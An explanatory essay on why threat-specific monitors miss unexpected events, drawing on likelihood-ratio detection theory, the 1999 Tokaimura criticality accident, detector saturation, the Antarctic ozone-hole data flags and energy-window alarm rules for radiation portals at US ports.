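# How monitors built for expected threats miss, or catch, unexpected events

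## How a monitor decides that something is wrong

A monitor is a system that watches for danger and raises an alarm when it detects it. Examples include smoke alarms, radiation detectors at border crossings, health agencies' registries of disease cases, the instruments in a reactor control room, and classifiers that scan the inputs and outputs of AI systems for signs of misuse. The term covers the whole chain, from the sensor to the person who investigates the alarm. Most monitors have a specification, which lists or describes the dangers their builders wanted them to detect. An unanticipated event is a harmful or otherwise important event that the specification does not describe. Whether such an event raises an alarm depends largely on how the monitor turns readings into alarms. Two statisticians worked out the basic mathematics of this problem in 1933.

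### Four stages

A typical monitor has four stages: a sensor, data processing, an alarm rule and human review. *Detection of radioactive materials at borders* (2002), an International Atomic Energy Agency guide for customs officers and police, describes all four stages of such a monitor.

The sensor turns some part of the physical world into a signal. At a truck crossing, it is two pillars full of detectors, and trucks drive between them at no more than 8 kilometres an hour. The detectors measure gamma radiation and, on some models, neutrons. They do not register anything else, including alpha particles and low-energy gamma rays, which may never get through the walls of the truck. No instrument responds to every type and energy of radiation, so the specification affects the choice of sensor. The IAEA tells buyers to decide beforehand which materials they expect and which they want to detect.

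Data processing reduces the signal to a few numbers. The border monitor measures background radiation while the lane is empty, regularly updates that figure, and calculates the excess over background when a truck is in the lane. The excess does not show the energies of the individual gamma rays, which would identify the isotope. An officer can measure those energies afterwards with a hand-held instrument, but normally does so only for a truck that has set off the alarm.

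The alarm rule compares the number with a threshold, above which the monitor raises an alarm, and outputs a yes or a no. A truck that scores just below the threshold gets the same answer as a truck with no radioactive cargo.

After an alarm, officers repeat the measurement, look for the source, identify the isotope and decide what to do. Under the IAEA's *Expert Support in the Assessment of Alarms and Alerts*, a draft guide for the specialists who help with difficult cases, officers either release whatever caused the alarm or hold it for further investigation. The specialists can also start from an "information alert", such as a medical report or a press story. Without an alarm or an alert, though, nobody has a reason to look. The draft suggests that experts review closed alarms from time to time to improve later assessments, but this review would not include a truck that passed without setting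 off an alarm.

### Errors and thresholds

A kitchen smoke alarm illustrates three ways a monitor can go wrong. If it stays silent during a fire, that is a miss. If it sounds because of a random fluctuation in its sensor, with nothing unusual in the air, that is a false alarm. If it sounds because of real but harmless smoke from frying bacon, that is a nuisance alarm. Recall is the share of real events that the monitor flags, so if alarms sound in nine out of ten burning kitchens, recall is 90%.

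People call both kinds of unwanted alarm "false", but they need different solutions. Measuring again usually reveals a chance fluctuation, but it doesn't help with bacon smoke, because the smoke is really there. "Cooking is almost a fire," says the fire researcher Amy Mensch in *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Radiation monitors at borders have the same problem with granite, porcelain and cat litter, which the trade outlet HSToday lists as naturally radioactive. The IAEA calls nuisance alarms "innocent alarms", and in its 2002 guide it expected them to make up most actual alarms at borders.

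Nuisance alarms are harmful because they teach people to stop listening to alarms. In connection with a study it began in 2008, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that occupants had disabled as many as 20% of the smoke alarms in American homes, often because of cooking. Since 2024 the American manufacturing standard, UL 217, has required new alarms to stay silent while two hamburger patties broil ten feet away. The same edition also requires more sensitivity to fire, partly because the polyurethane foam in modern sofas burns faster than the cotton and horsehair used in early tests. None of the 45 older alarms that NIST tested in 2016 could meet the new requirements. Mensch, Veley and Cleary (2024) then cooked bacon, toast and grilled cheese under old and new models, and the new ones, though more sensitive to fire, did about as well as the old at staying silent.

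Such a gain has to come from a better instrument, because moving the threshold on the same instrument only trades one error for another. The IAEA guide gives figures for a border monitor. Suppose the authorities want to investigate any truck above a certain radiation level. If they set the alarm at exactly that level, they will miss half of the trucks at that level, because radioactive decay is random and half of the readings will be too low. To catch 99.9% of them, the threshold has to be at least three standard deviations below the investigation level. To keep false alarms down to 1 in 10,000, it also has to be at least four standard deviations above the average background. The investigation level therefore has to be about seven standard deviations above background to meet both aims, which the IAEA equates with 1.2 times the natural level for a typical detector. Raising the investigation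 level to 1.4 times background cuts innocent alarms roughly tenfold, from ten a day to one on a lane with 1,000 trucks, but lets some of the fainter sources through.

### The likelihood-ratio test

The border monitor compares one number with a threshold, but most monitors take several measurements, and the designer has to choose which combinations of readings should raise an alarm. *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) gives the standard way to choose them.

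Before Neyman and Pearson, the common method was to ask how improbable an observation would be if nothing special were going on. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had doubted that this could work. If some stars appear closer together in the sky than chance would usually place them, he questioned whether it follows that they form a system. Neyman and Pearson agreed. They argued that a grouping's improbability, however extreme, does not by itself point to another cause, and that every exact value of a continuous quantity has probability zero anyway. They gave up trying to establish whether a particular hypothesis is true and looked for a "rule of behaviour" that would not go wrong too often in the long run. To compare rules, they had to specify an alternative hypothesis and work out how often each rule would detect it when it was true.

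With one expected threat, the best rule scores each reading by how much better the threat explains it than normal conditions do. In symbols, the score is the likelihood ratio

p(reading | threat) / p(reading | normal)

and the monitor raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds a constant. The reasoning resembles the spending of a budget. Fix the false-alarm rate at one in a thousand. Each reading that the designer adds to the alarm region uses up part of that allowance, in proportion to how often normal conditions produce the reading, and adds to recall in proportion to how often the threat produces it. The designer should therefore take the readings with the highest ratio first and stop when the allowance runs out. Neyman and Pearson proved that no other region with the same false-alarm rate has higher recall. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma* notes that the result often goes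 by the name of the fundamental lemma of mathematical statistics.

Choosing the constant is a matter of judgement. Neyman and Pearson cite Laplace's problem of how many judges must vote to convict a prisoner, and say the answer depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals. Mathematical methods can keep both risks as low as possible, but somebody has to decide how to weigh them.

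The proof applies only to the named alternative. Neyman and Pearson illustrate this with a diagram of one cluster of normal readings and two alternatives lying in different directions from it. The best alarm region for one alternative is not the best for the other. For such cases they propose a compromise region that takes in all the listed alternatives, but they say it is not clear to them whether this region has the same unique standing. The calculation does not include alternatives that nobody listed.

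### A worked example

A hypothetical monitor records the smoke density x and air temperature y in a room, each measured in standard deviations from its usual value. Normal readings follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution centred on (0, 0) with unit variance in each direction. The specification lists one threat, a smouldering fire that gives off smoke but hardly any heat. Readings from such a fire have the same scatter around (4, 0).

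The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is easier to handle than the ratio itself, and it gives the same alarms. Up to a constant factor, the density of normal readings is exp(−(x² + y²)/2), and that of the threat is exp(−((x − 4)² + y²)/2). The log score is therefore

½[x² + y² − (x − 4)² − y²] = 4x − 8.

The y² terms cancel, so the best possible detector for this threat does not use temperature and raises an alarm whenever x exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 3.09 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, because a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 3.09 about once in a thousand readings. The threat's readings centre on x = 4, so about 82% of them exceed the threshold. By the lemma, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate can catch more of these fires.

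A reading of (0, 8) means the room is extremely hot and has no smoke. Normal conditions would produce a reading that far from the centre about once in 80 trillion readings. The log score for (0, 8) is 4 × 0 − 8 = −8.

| Reading (x, y) | What it is | Log score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | the most ordinary reading | −8 | no |
| (4, 0) | a typical smouldering fire | +8 | yes |
| (0, 8) | great heat, no smoke | −8 | no |
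| (−4, 0) | air far clearer than usual | −24 | no |
| (4, 8) | smoke and great heat | +8 | yes |

The hot room gets exactly the same score as the most ordinary reading. Its reading is very unlikely under normal conditions but about 3,000 times less likely in a smouldering fire, and the score depends only on how those two likelihoods compare. The reading at (−4, 0) is also very unusual, yet it scores lower than any typical normal reading. Smoke together with great heat does raise an alarm, but only because of the smoke.

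If hot-room events scatter around (0, 8) as the other readings scatter around their own centres, the monitor will flag 0.1% of them, the same rate at which it flags normal readings. Lowering the threshold does not help, because a setting that caught half of the hot rooms would also raise an alarm for half of all normal readings.

All of this happens even when the monitor is designed correctly. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Detection, coding, and decoding*, a chapter from Robert Gallager's course on digital communications, shows that measurements at right angles to the expected signal do not affect the score if they contain only independent noise. This result is sometimes called the "theorem of irrelevance". An engineer who relies on it can delete the temperature data and lose no recall for the fire the monitor was built to detect. Gallager assumes that exactly one of the listed hypotheses is true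 each time. That suits a radio receiver, where the sender has transmitted one of a known set of signals. He warns that it does not always suit an experiment that looks for a new phenomenon, because there may be no sensible way to assign probabilities beforehand.

This monitor classes any reading unlike the listed threat as normal, even if the reading is unusual. Anomaly detection instead flags readings that depart from a model of normal readings, and it doesn't use a list of threats.

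### Faint threats and deliberate evasion

A monitor may also stay silent when it misses a threat it was built to detect. The IAEA guide lists technical reasons why an instrument may fail to detect radioactive material. The source may be weak, shielded or too far away. The instrument may respond too slowly for a passing truck, be out of calibration or be broken. In each case, the monitor could have detected the material under better conditions.

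In the worked example, readings from a faint smouldering fire might centre on (1, 0) instead of (4, 0). The threshold of 3.09 then catches under 2% of such fires, which is almost as bad as the figure for the hot room. Lowering the threshold to 1.64 raises recall to about 26%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate to 5%. If the fire persists, averaging sixteen independent readings cuts the noise to a quarter and raises recall to 82%, with false alarms still at the original 0.1%. Averaging doesn't help with the hot room, because its average smoke density is still zero, so the designer has to change what the monitor scores.

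Deliberate evasion is a separate problem because someone has arranged for the reading to look harmless. The IAEA warns that a knowledgeable smuggler may shield a source until the radiation outside the container falls below detectable levels, and it suggests other screening methods and intelligence as possible remedies. Smugglers can also adapt when the authorities change the monitor. An unanticipated event involves no such opponent, and an officer may wave the truck through even though the detector is perfectly calibrated and the driver is honest.

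## Events the sensor or the data processing cannot register

In the worked example, the log recorded the hot room's temperature, so an investigator could have found it there. Other events leave less evidence. A monitor may have no sensor for the quantity that changes, or its sensor may read low because the signal is too strong. Software may also set aside a correct reading because it falls outside the range the programmers allowed. Changing the alarm threshold does not help in these cases, because the alarm rule never receives the correct reading.

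### Gamma monitors at Tokaimura

On 30 September 1999, three workers at JCO's uranium processing plant in Tokaimura, a village about 120 km north-east of Tokyo, were preparing a uranium solution for an experimental reactor. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, made up 18.8% of the uranium by mass. The workers poured the solution from steel buckets straight into a precipitation tank, bypassing a column whose shape would have prevented a chain reaction. At about 10:35 the tank held some 16 kg of uranium, compared with a licence limit of 2.4 kg, and the solution became critical, meaning that its fissions released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. The reaction continued for about 20 hours. An IAEA team visited two weeks later and described the accident in its *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999).

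A chain reaction gives off both gamma rays and neutrons. JCO's alarm system had gamma monitors but no neutron monitors. The gamma alarms sounded and the workers left the building, but the staff could not tell from the alarms that the source was a chain reaction, or that it was still going on.

JCO had no neutron monitors because neither the company nor its regulator expected a chain reaction. The IAEA team found no emergency procedures for one either, since planners thought the scenario unrealistic. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its *Review of the Tokai-mura Criticality Accident* (2000), traced the gap to the licensing review, which had found "no possibility of criticality accident occurrence due to malfunction and other failures", so the authorities did not require a criticality alarm and JCO did not install one. Masashi Kanamori, a safety manager at a nearby nuclear institute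 who joined the emergency response, also writes in *JCO criticality accident termination operation* (2001) that the plant lacked neutron detectors because nobody had anticipated such an accident. The licensing review had relied heavily on workers following the approved procedure. JCO had since changed the procedure without asking the regulator, and on the day of the accident the workers departed even from the changed version.

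### The experts' first judgement

According to the longer English version of Kanamori's account (2010), JCO's site manager telephoned him at about 12:30 to ask for radiation instruments and people who could use them. Kanamori's employer, the Japan Nuclear Cycle Development Institute (JNC), gathered its specialists in criticality, uranium enrichment and disaster prevention. They had conflicting reports, one of a possible criticality accident and one of a possible explosion. They also knew from gamma measurements that something was still emitting radiation.

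Most of the experts thought a chemical explosion of uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in enrichment, was more likely. Plants like JCO's had well-established methods of preventing criticality, and the experts found many past explosions of this compound at uranium facilities but hardly any criticality accidents. The gamma readings did not change their minds, since radioactive material scattered by an explosion would also keep emitting gamma rays. Their judgement was reasonable given what they knew, and they learned only later that JCO's first report had mentioned a possible criticality accident.

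There had been no explosion at the JCO plant, and the IAEA team later found the roof undamaged, but the rumour of one spread well beyond Japan. Fujimoto and Bhanot recount in *Nuclear accident in Tokai, Japan* (1999) that BBC news programmes showed a hole in the roof all day. British specialists who knew JCO's process could not understand how it could have caused an explosion. The footage turned out to show an earlier fire in Tokai.

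Kanamori and three colleagues left for JCO at about 14:20. They took meters for alpha, beta and gamma radiation, but none for neutrons. At the plant they learned that JCO had a few gamma instruments but no equipment for alpha rays or neutrons.

The first clue was a reading of 200 to 300 counts per minute on the alpha meters, both on surfaces and in the air. Kanamori's team reasoned that either alpha-emitting dust had contaminated all the air, in which case everyone on the site needed a mask, or there were neutrons over a wide area. A second round of measurements gave almost the same count everywhere. One team leader had worked at a plutonium plant, where airborne contamination gave erratic counts, and he knew that alpha instruments also respond to neutrons. The team concluded that the chain reaction was probably still running, and at about 15:30 it asked JNC for neutron instruments.

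A neutron dose meter arrived at about 16:30, six hours after the accident began. It showed 200 microsieverts an hour on the first floor of the administration building and 600 on the second. At 17:05 a colleague measured 4 millisieverts an hour at the edge of the site. Kanamori calls this reading direct evidence that the chain reaction was continuing. At that rate, a person standing there would receive the annual limit for members of the public, 1 millisievert, in 15 minutes.

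This clue existed only because the alpha meters also responded to neutrons. Interpreting it required someone who knew about that defect and had seen real airborne contamination before.

### What a neutron detector would have shown

Neutron detectors were running nearby, at a fusion research site of the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute. A delegation sent to Japan by Richardson, then US energy secretary, reported that two of them had registered the first pulse (Richardson, 2000). *Neutron dose and power released by the JCO criticality accident in Tokai-mura* (Imanaka, 2000) places the monitoring posts 1.7 and 2.0 km from JCO and estimates the neutron doses there at 0.096 and 0.014 microsieverts. Even the larger dose is less than half an hour of normal background gamma radiation at JCO's fence.

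The neutron record was nevertheless clear. Fujimoto and Bhanot report that the detector 1.7 km away registered a sharp neutron peak at 10:35, while the gamma monitor at the same site showed only a relatively small increase. The campaign group WISE Uranium Project reports a reading of 0.26 microsieverts an hour two minutes after the reaction started, 10 to 100 times the normal neutron level. According to the trade journal NEI Magazine, the neutron readings then stayed slightly raised, indicating that the reaction continued for about 17 and a half hours. It is unclear when the emergency teams first learned of this record.

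Near the plant, gamma radiation was high enough to measure, but the readings could not show whether the chain reaction was still running, because fission products keep emitting gamma rays after a reaction ends. The IAEA report compares neutron and gamma readings from the following morning, when workers stopped the reaction by draining the cooling water that surrounded the tank and reflected neutrons back into the solution. By about 06:30 the neutron dose rate had fallen below the detection limit, but the gamma dose rate close to the building was still several millisieverts an hour. Gamma monitors also measured only the smaller part of the radiation dose, since the neutron dose rate during the accident was several times to ten times the gamma dose rate out to at least 800 metres.

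Japan's official inquiry concluded that the accident's effects were greater because officials took so long to establish whether the reaction was continuing (Nuclear Safety Commission, *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee*, 1999). It recommended equipment that can detect a continuing criticality directly. The NRC thought the early confusion might also explain why three emergency workers received unplanned doses, and noted that several people at a nearby lumber yard heard nothing about leaving until about 15:00.

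A neutron monitor would not have protected the three men preparing the solution, who received severe doses in the building where the reaction began. One of them died that December. The monitor could have saved time afterwards, but it is hard to say how much, because the emergency teams also lacked drawings of the pipes, equipment for stopping a chain reaction and clear authority to send people in.

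### Saturation

A detector that counts radiation one pulse at a time can also show a small number when the true value is enormous, even though it measures the right quantity. After each pulse, the detector needs a short recovery period, called its dead time, before it can record another. In a Geiger counter, this is roughly the time the electric charge from the last discharge takes to clear.

In a *paralysable* counter, a particle that arrives during the dead time is not recorded but starts the dead time again. The counter therefore records a particle only if no other particle arrived in the preceding interval τ. If particles arrive at random at an average rate n, the probability of an empty interval of length τ is exp(−nτ). The recorded rate is therefore

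m = n·exp(−nτ).

At low rates the exponential factor is close to 1 and the counter is nearly accurate. As the true rate rises, the factor falls, and eventually it falls faster than n grows. With a dead time of 100 microseconds, the formula gives these values:

| True rate (per second) | Recorded rate (per second) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 905 |
| 10,000 | 3,680 |
| 50,000 | 337 |
| 100,000 | 4.5 |

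The recorded rate reaches its maximum when the true rate n equals 1/τ, here 10,000 particles a second. Above that rate, more radiation gives a lower reading. At 100,000 particles a second, they arrive so close together that the counter almost never recovers, and it shows about 4.5 counts a second, the same reading it would give at a true rate of about 4.5.

An alarm that depends on this counter has an upper limit that its designer may not have intended. Suppose the alarm sounds when the recorded rate exceeds 1,000 a second. Setting m = 1,000 in the equation gives two true rates, about 1,120 and 35,800 a second. The alarm sounds only between these rates, so it is silent above 35,800, where the danger is greater. Lowering the threshold to 100 a second raises the upper limit to about 65,000 but does not remove it.

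A *non-paralysable* counter ignores particles that arrive during the dead time, without restarting it. Its recorded rate is n/(1 + nτ), which keeps rising towards 1/τ as the true rate n increases. With the same dead time, it would record about 9,100 particles a second at a true rate of 100,000, which is too low by a factor of eleven but still high enough to trigger the alarm. Real detectors often behave somewhere between the two models.

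Mathematical correction works well at moderate rates but fails for a heavily overloaded paralysable counter, because each reading below the maximum corresponds to two possible true rates. Modern instruments therefore rely on additional hardware or a second kind of measurement. Some measure the average current through the detector, which stays high when pulses merge, and hold the display at full scale when that current exceeds a limit. Some switch to a second, less sensitive detector at high rates. An ionisation chamber can avoid pulse counting by measuring the total current that the radiation produces in a gas, although it too has an upper limit.

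Reading off the top of the scale is a milder fault than reading low, because the user knows that the true value is higher than the instrument can show. It can still make a measurement impossible. At Tokaimura, Kanamori's team wanted to check people's skin and clothes for radioactive material, but when a team leader tried a beta and gamma contamination meter, the surrounding gamma radiation drove the reading off the normal scale. The team's ionisation chamber gave a usable figure at about that time, 30 to 50 microsieverts an hour, but this was the radiation level in the area and did not show who was contaminated.

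More than 100 people were waiting in the administration building. The team looked for a shielded room in which the contamination meter would work and found a cobalt irradiation facility on the site, but radiation from the accident had triggered an interlock there and the door would not open. The team instead moved 69 people by bus to a community centre and surveyed them there that evening.

The survey found contamination on seven people. Whole-body measurements then found sodium-24 in all seven, which the team had not expected. Neutrons produce this isotope from the ordinary sodium in the body, so the measurement was evidence of neutron exposure. Tests later found sodium-24 in 33 JCO employees, who had no neutron monitor around them. Kanamori suggests the method for finding people with high doses after such an accident.

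### A range check over Antarctica

In October 1983 NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite measured exceptionally low ozone over Antarctica. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, and scientists already suspected that chlorofluorocarbons, industrial gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying this ozone. In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published the first widely noticed report of the loss, based on measurements from the ground. According to the popular account, NASA already had the evidence, but its software discarded the low values and nobody noticed.

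Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, two NASA scientists who worked on the satellite data, contest this in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). They explain that the satellite measured ultraviolet sunlight that the atmosphere scattered back into space, and the software had to work backwards from that light to the amount of ozone. Such calculations are unstable on their own, because a small error in the light can produce a large error in the answer. The programmers stabilized the calculation by starting from typical ozone profiles, each describing how much ozone there is at each altitude. They had built these profiles from earlier measurements by balloons, rockets and other instruments.

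The 1984 software had 21 standard profiles, with ozone totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units (100 units equal a layer of pure ozone 1 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure). The software could not reliably process readings far outside this range and flagged them as questionable. The range was more than a simple cutoff, because the calculation had to start from a profile and the programmers had none for an atmosphere with very little ozone.

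McPeters had already described the flag in a letter to the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim, who published it in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990). The cutoff for low values was 180 Dobson units, and before 1983 nobody had reported a reliable measurement below it. The main ozone instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and encoding or transmission errors were bound to make some of them wrong. Nobody could have inspected every measurement, so some automatic screening was necessary.

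The ozone loss over Antarctica was large and came back each spring. Scientists had expected chlorofluorocarbons to affect ozone first at an altitude of about 40 km, where there is little of it, and to reduce the global total by only about 1% a decade. An expert panel had judged the satellite's ultraviolet instruments, which had degraded in orbit, unsuitable for detecting such a small change.

Data processing ran almost nine months behind, so the team did not process the October 1983 measurements until June 1984. (McPeters's earlier letter gives July, and other accounts give August.) The number of flags rose sharply. The team first suspected the instrument, which was well past its planned lifetime of one year, but soon ruled that out. It then looked for a measurement from the ground, as satellite teams usually do.

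The only suitable data for checking the satellite's reading came from a South Pole station that the team knew and trusted. The station had reported about 300 Dobson units, roughly twice the satellite's figure and normal for the place, so the satellite's reading looked like a mistake. The station's figures were wrong because its observers had used the wrong wavelengths, as its scientists acknowledged in 1986. Values from the British station at Halley Bay would have agreed with the satellite, but the British did not send their data to the international archive that NASA used.

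In October 1984 the South Pole station sent new data directly to the NASA team, and the data confirmed the satellite's low values. Bhartia and McPeters say their team submitted a conference abstract on the finding in December, five months before Farman's paper appeared.

To map the hole, the team still had to give the software a starting profile for ozone totals below 200 units, so it extrapolated linearly from the two lowest profiles, for 200 and 250 units. At each altitude, the ozone in a 150-unit profile, for example, is twice the 200-unit value minus the 250-unit value. Later balloon measurements showed that these extrapolated profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, but the resulting maps were close to those NASA later produced with correct profiles.

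### Did nobody notice?

Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, had often repeated the popular story before he checked it. Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, found that part of it was true. A flag for low values did mark much of the ozone hole as doubtful data, but the NASA team had noticed the flags and investigated them. McPeters traces the story to a television interview in which a colleague not directly involved in the processing gave a wrong answer.

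Farman gave a different account in an oral-history interview, which a reader quotes beneath Gavin's article. He said about 70% of the October data had flags and that "no-one was looking at it". He thought NASA learned of the losses around January 1985. He also complained that nobody received a message showing how much data the software had set aside that month.

Both sides had a stake in who came first and were recalling events years later, so the conference abstract is better evidence than anybody's memory. Its title mentions low ozone in both October 1983 and October 1984, which fits NASA's account of a check completed in late 1984. Gavin later added a copy of the submitted text to his article. The abstract does not prove Bhartia and McPeters's claim that somebody reacted within hours of the first flags. Farman still agreed with them on the central point, acknowledging that the software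 had not deleted the values and that NASA could go back to them.

*Discovering the ozone hole* (Kleespies, 2015) describes an earlier episode that reflects less well on NASA. In 1978 Thomas Kleespies was a young programmer on the agency's ozone team, which was reprocessing 1970 and 1971 data from an earlier satellite. He recalls being asked to map where the calculation failed. It could fail in eight ways, one of which was an ozone value below a lower limit that he believes was 200 Dobson units. Those failures were mostly over Antarctica. When he presented the map, senior scientists discussed it for most of an hour without resolving the matter.

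Bhartia and McPeters confirm that the older satellite occasionally measured very low ozone over Antarctica, and that nobody knew whether the values were errors. Kleespies likes to say that he discovered the ozone hole, though he concedes that what he saw was at most an early sign. Even that is doubtful, because a few low readings from 1970 do not show a decline. Farman's paper was alarming because it showed ozone falling from year to year, which nobody could have seen in two years of data.

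If Kleespies remembers the limit correctly, though, the case for the later cutoff had a weakness. Part of the justification was that no reliable measurement had ever been so low. But the earlier software had classed very low values as failures, so the satellite record would have appeared to contain no reliable measurements that low, whether or not the values were real. Ground stations had not reported such values either, which independently supported the cutoff, but Antarctica had few stations and NASA did not receive the data from all of them.

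Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, also reported the low values to NASA in a letter to its Wallops Island centre on 10 October 1983. He wrote that ozone at Halley Bay was about 200 Dobson units and asked whether satellite data could confirm it. Wallops measured ozone from the ground and with balloons and rockets, while another NASA centre, Goddard, handled the satellite instruments. A manager replied that he had passed the letter to a colleague, and Bhartia and McPeters found no record that it went any further. Goddard could not have answered at the time because it had not processed the data. By the following summer, however, the Goddard team was looking for exactly the kind of ground measurement that Shanklin had reported.

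Little of the delay came from the range check itself. About eight months passed between the measurements and their processing, and another four before the South Pole data confirmed them. The team then waited ten months to present its map, at a conference in Prague in August 1985, three months after Farman's paper appeared.

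## Alarm rules and test lists built from known threats

Even when neither the sensor nor the software loses an unexpected event, a monitor can fail to sound an alarm, as the smoke monitor did in the hot room, because its designers wrote the alarm rule for a different danger. This can happen at ports, where radiation monitors have to let many harmless radioactive loads through. Designers have managed this by tuning the alarm to the materials they most want to stop. When an alarm does sound, somebody has to identify the cause, usually by comparing it with a list of known causes. A cause missing from the list may be mistaken for one that is on it.

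### Counting gamma rays at a port

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, installed radiation portal monitors for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) soon after the attacks of September 2001. By 2016 about 1,300 were in use, according to Marine Link's *US Ports See Improved Radiation Detecting* (2016). A PNNL conference paper, *Overview of Portal Monitoring at Border Crossings*, lists the items of concern: nuclear warheads, devices that scatter radioactive material, and "special nuclear material", meaning plutonium and the kinds of uranium that can fuel a weapon.

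Every vehicle drives through a first monitor, and officers send the questionable ones to a second inspection. The first monitor's alarm rule must catch real threats with high probability without overloading the second inspection with naturally radioactive cargo and medical isotopes.

The gamma detectors are panels of plastic scintillator, which gives off a flash of light when a gamma ray deposits energy in it. The plastic is cheap enough for very large panels, but it measures energy poorly because a gamma ray usually scatters in it and leaves only part of its energy behind. Many installations have four panels, which record a profile of counts while the vehicle passes (Weier, O'Brien and colleagues, 2004, *Data-based Considerations in Portal Radiation Monitoring of Cargo Vehicles*).

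The simplest alarm rule compares the gross count, the total number of gamma rays at all energies, with the background. When a truck enters the lane, the count dips because the truck's body blocks some of the natural radiation from the surroundings, and the rule has to allow for this.

Granite causes more trouble than the dip. A gross-count rule gives the same result for 600 extra counts whether they come from granite or plutonium. If a port receives a lot of stone and tile, its operators have to raise the threshold until most of those loads pass, which also lets small amounts of nuclear material through.

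### Energy windows

Plastic does provide some information about energy, because a brighter flash means that the gamma ray deposited more of it. A monitor can therefore sort its counts into broad energy ranges, called windows, and compare them. Ely, Kouzes and colleagues (2006), in *The Use of Energy Windowing to Discriminate SNM from NORM*, describe this method and report that ports were already using it to reduce nuisance alarms. (SNM is special nuclear material, and NORM is naturally occurring radioactive material.)

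With two windows, the monitor divides the low-energy count by the high-energy count. Most of the natural background comes from potassium, uranium and thorium in soil and building materials, and granite contains the same elements. A load of granite therefore adds counts to both windows in roughly the same proportion as the background, and the ratio barely changes. Weapons material adds mostly low-energy counts. Highly enriched uranium emits strongly near 186 keV (thousand electronvolts) and plutonium mainly between about 100 and 500 keV, whereas natural potassium emits at 1,460 keV. A ratio well above the background's points to nuclear material, even if the total count is normal.

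Energy-based alarm rules improve detection of the listed threats. *Overview of Portal Monitoring at Border Crossings* reports that wherever naturally radioactive cargo limits how low the alarm threshold can be set, these rules are significantly more likely than gross-count rules to detect small sources of nuclear material.

The improvement depends on the source. Weier, Lopresti and colleagues (2006), in *Improved Performance of Energy Window Ratio Criteria Obtained Using Multiple Windows*, found that the first generation of equipment, which had only two windows, helped with certain types of source. Later equipment had more windows and could respond to more types. To estimate detection rates, they added counts from simulated sources to archived count profiles of real vehicles, then ran the alarm rules on the result. This method includes the variety of real cargo, but the testers must choose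 which sources to simulate, so a high detection rate applies only to sources they thought to include.

Even a method with "anomaly detection" in its name can depend on a list of expected threats. *Advanced Technical Approaches to Detect and Discern TENORM in Commercial Transportation* describes a PNNL algorithm called NSCRAD, which compares counts in several energy regions without trying to identify the isotope. Its developers chose those regions from the spectra of likely threats, which they sorted into three classes resembling depleted uranium, highly enriched uranium and plutonium. An unlisted source could still trigger an alarm by changing the counts in the same regions, but the developers did not choose the regions to detect such a source.

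### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a two-window monitor at a port records 1,000 low-energy and 500 high-energy counts for an ordinary truck, a ratio of 2.0. Random variation gives this ratio a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the operators set the alarm at 2.4, which an ordinary truck will rarely exceed. Three unusual loads arrive. One is granite, one contains a low-energy source on the port's list of threats, and one is metal that a foundry accidentally contaminated with a source of high-energy gamma rays. A real shipment of contaminated metal set off a monitor at Los Alamos in 1984.

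| Load | Low | High | Total | Ratio | Alarm above 2.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 2.0 | no |
| Granite | 1,400 | 700 | 2,100 | 2.0 | no |
| Listed source | 1,300 | 510 | 1,810 | 2.55 | yes |
| Contaminated metal | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 | 1.5 | no |

The window rule handles the granite and the listed source correctly, but it lets the contaminated metal through even though the metal produces 500 more counts than an ordinary truck. The standard deviation of the ordinary total is about 39 counts, so this excess is about 13 standard deviations, too large to plausibly be chance.

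A gross-count alarm at 1,700 would have stopped all three loads, including the granite. If granite arrives many times a day, the operators will want to set the threshold above 2,100 to let it pass. The metal, at 2,000, and the listed source, at 1,810, would then pass too. Adding the window rule would catch the listed source but not the metal.

The metal's ratio and the listed source's are both roughly five standard deviations from the ordinary value, but the metal's is on the low side, where the rule has no limit. The operators could add a second alarm for ratios below 1.6, which would catch the metal, but they would then have to inspect harmless goods whose radiation is also weighted towards high energies, possibly including potassium fertilizer. They may also have no reason to add the second limit until somebody thinks of contaminated metal.

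Some sources would escape both limits. An unlisted isotope that raised each window by 40% would produce 1,400 and 700 counts, the same as the granite. No alarm rule based on these two numbers can distinguish the isotope from the granite, so the port would need a detector with better energy resolution.

### Fewer alarms at American ports

In the IAEA's example of a border lane, the more sensitive setting gave innocent alarms for 1% of trucks. American ports had so many of these alarms that they became a staffing problem. From April 2014, CBP and PNNL changed the settings on monitors at 26 major seaports and 16 land crossings, and on all mobile units. Marine Link reports that alarms fell by an average of 78% at the seaports and 44% at the land crossings. The changes removed more than 230,000 alarms a year and saved 57,000 hours of processing, or about 15 minutes per alarm.

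The article does not give the number of alarms before the change, but its percentages allow a rough estimate. A reduction of 230,000 would be 78% of about 295,000 alarms or 44% of about 520,000, so if the averages hold for the total, the monitors had been producing between about 295,000 and 520,000 alarms a year.

Before the change, technicians usually calibrated every monitor to the same settings, which emphasised total radiation. PNNL instead analysed the cargo that passed through each monitor, worked out several possible settings and let CBP choose among them. The new settings put more weight on energy-sensitive rules.

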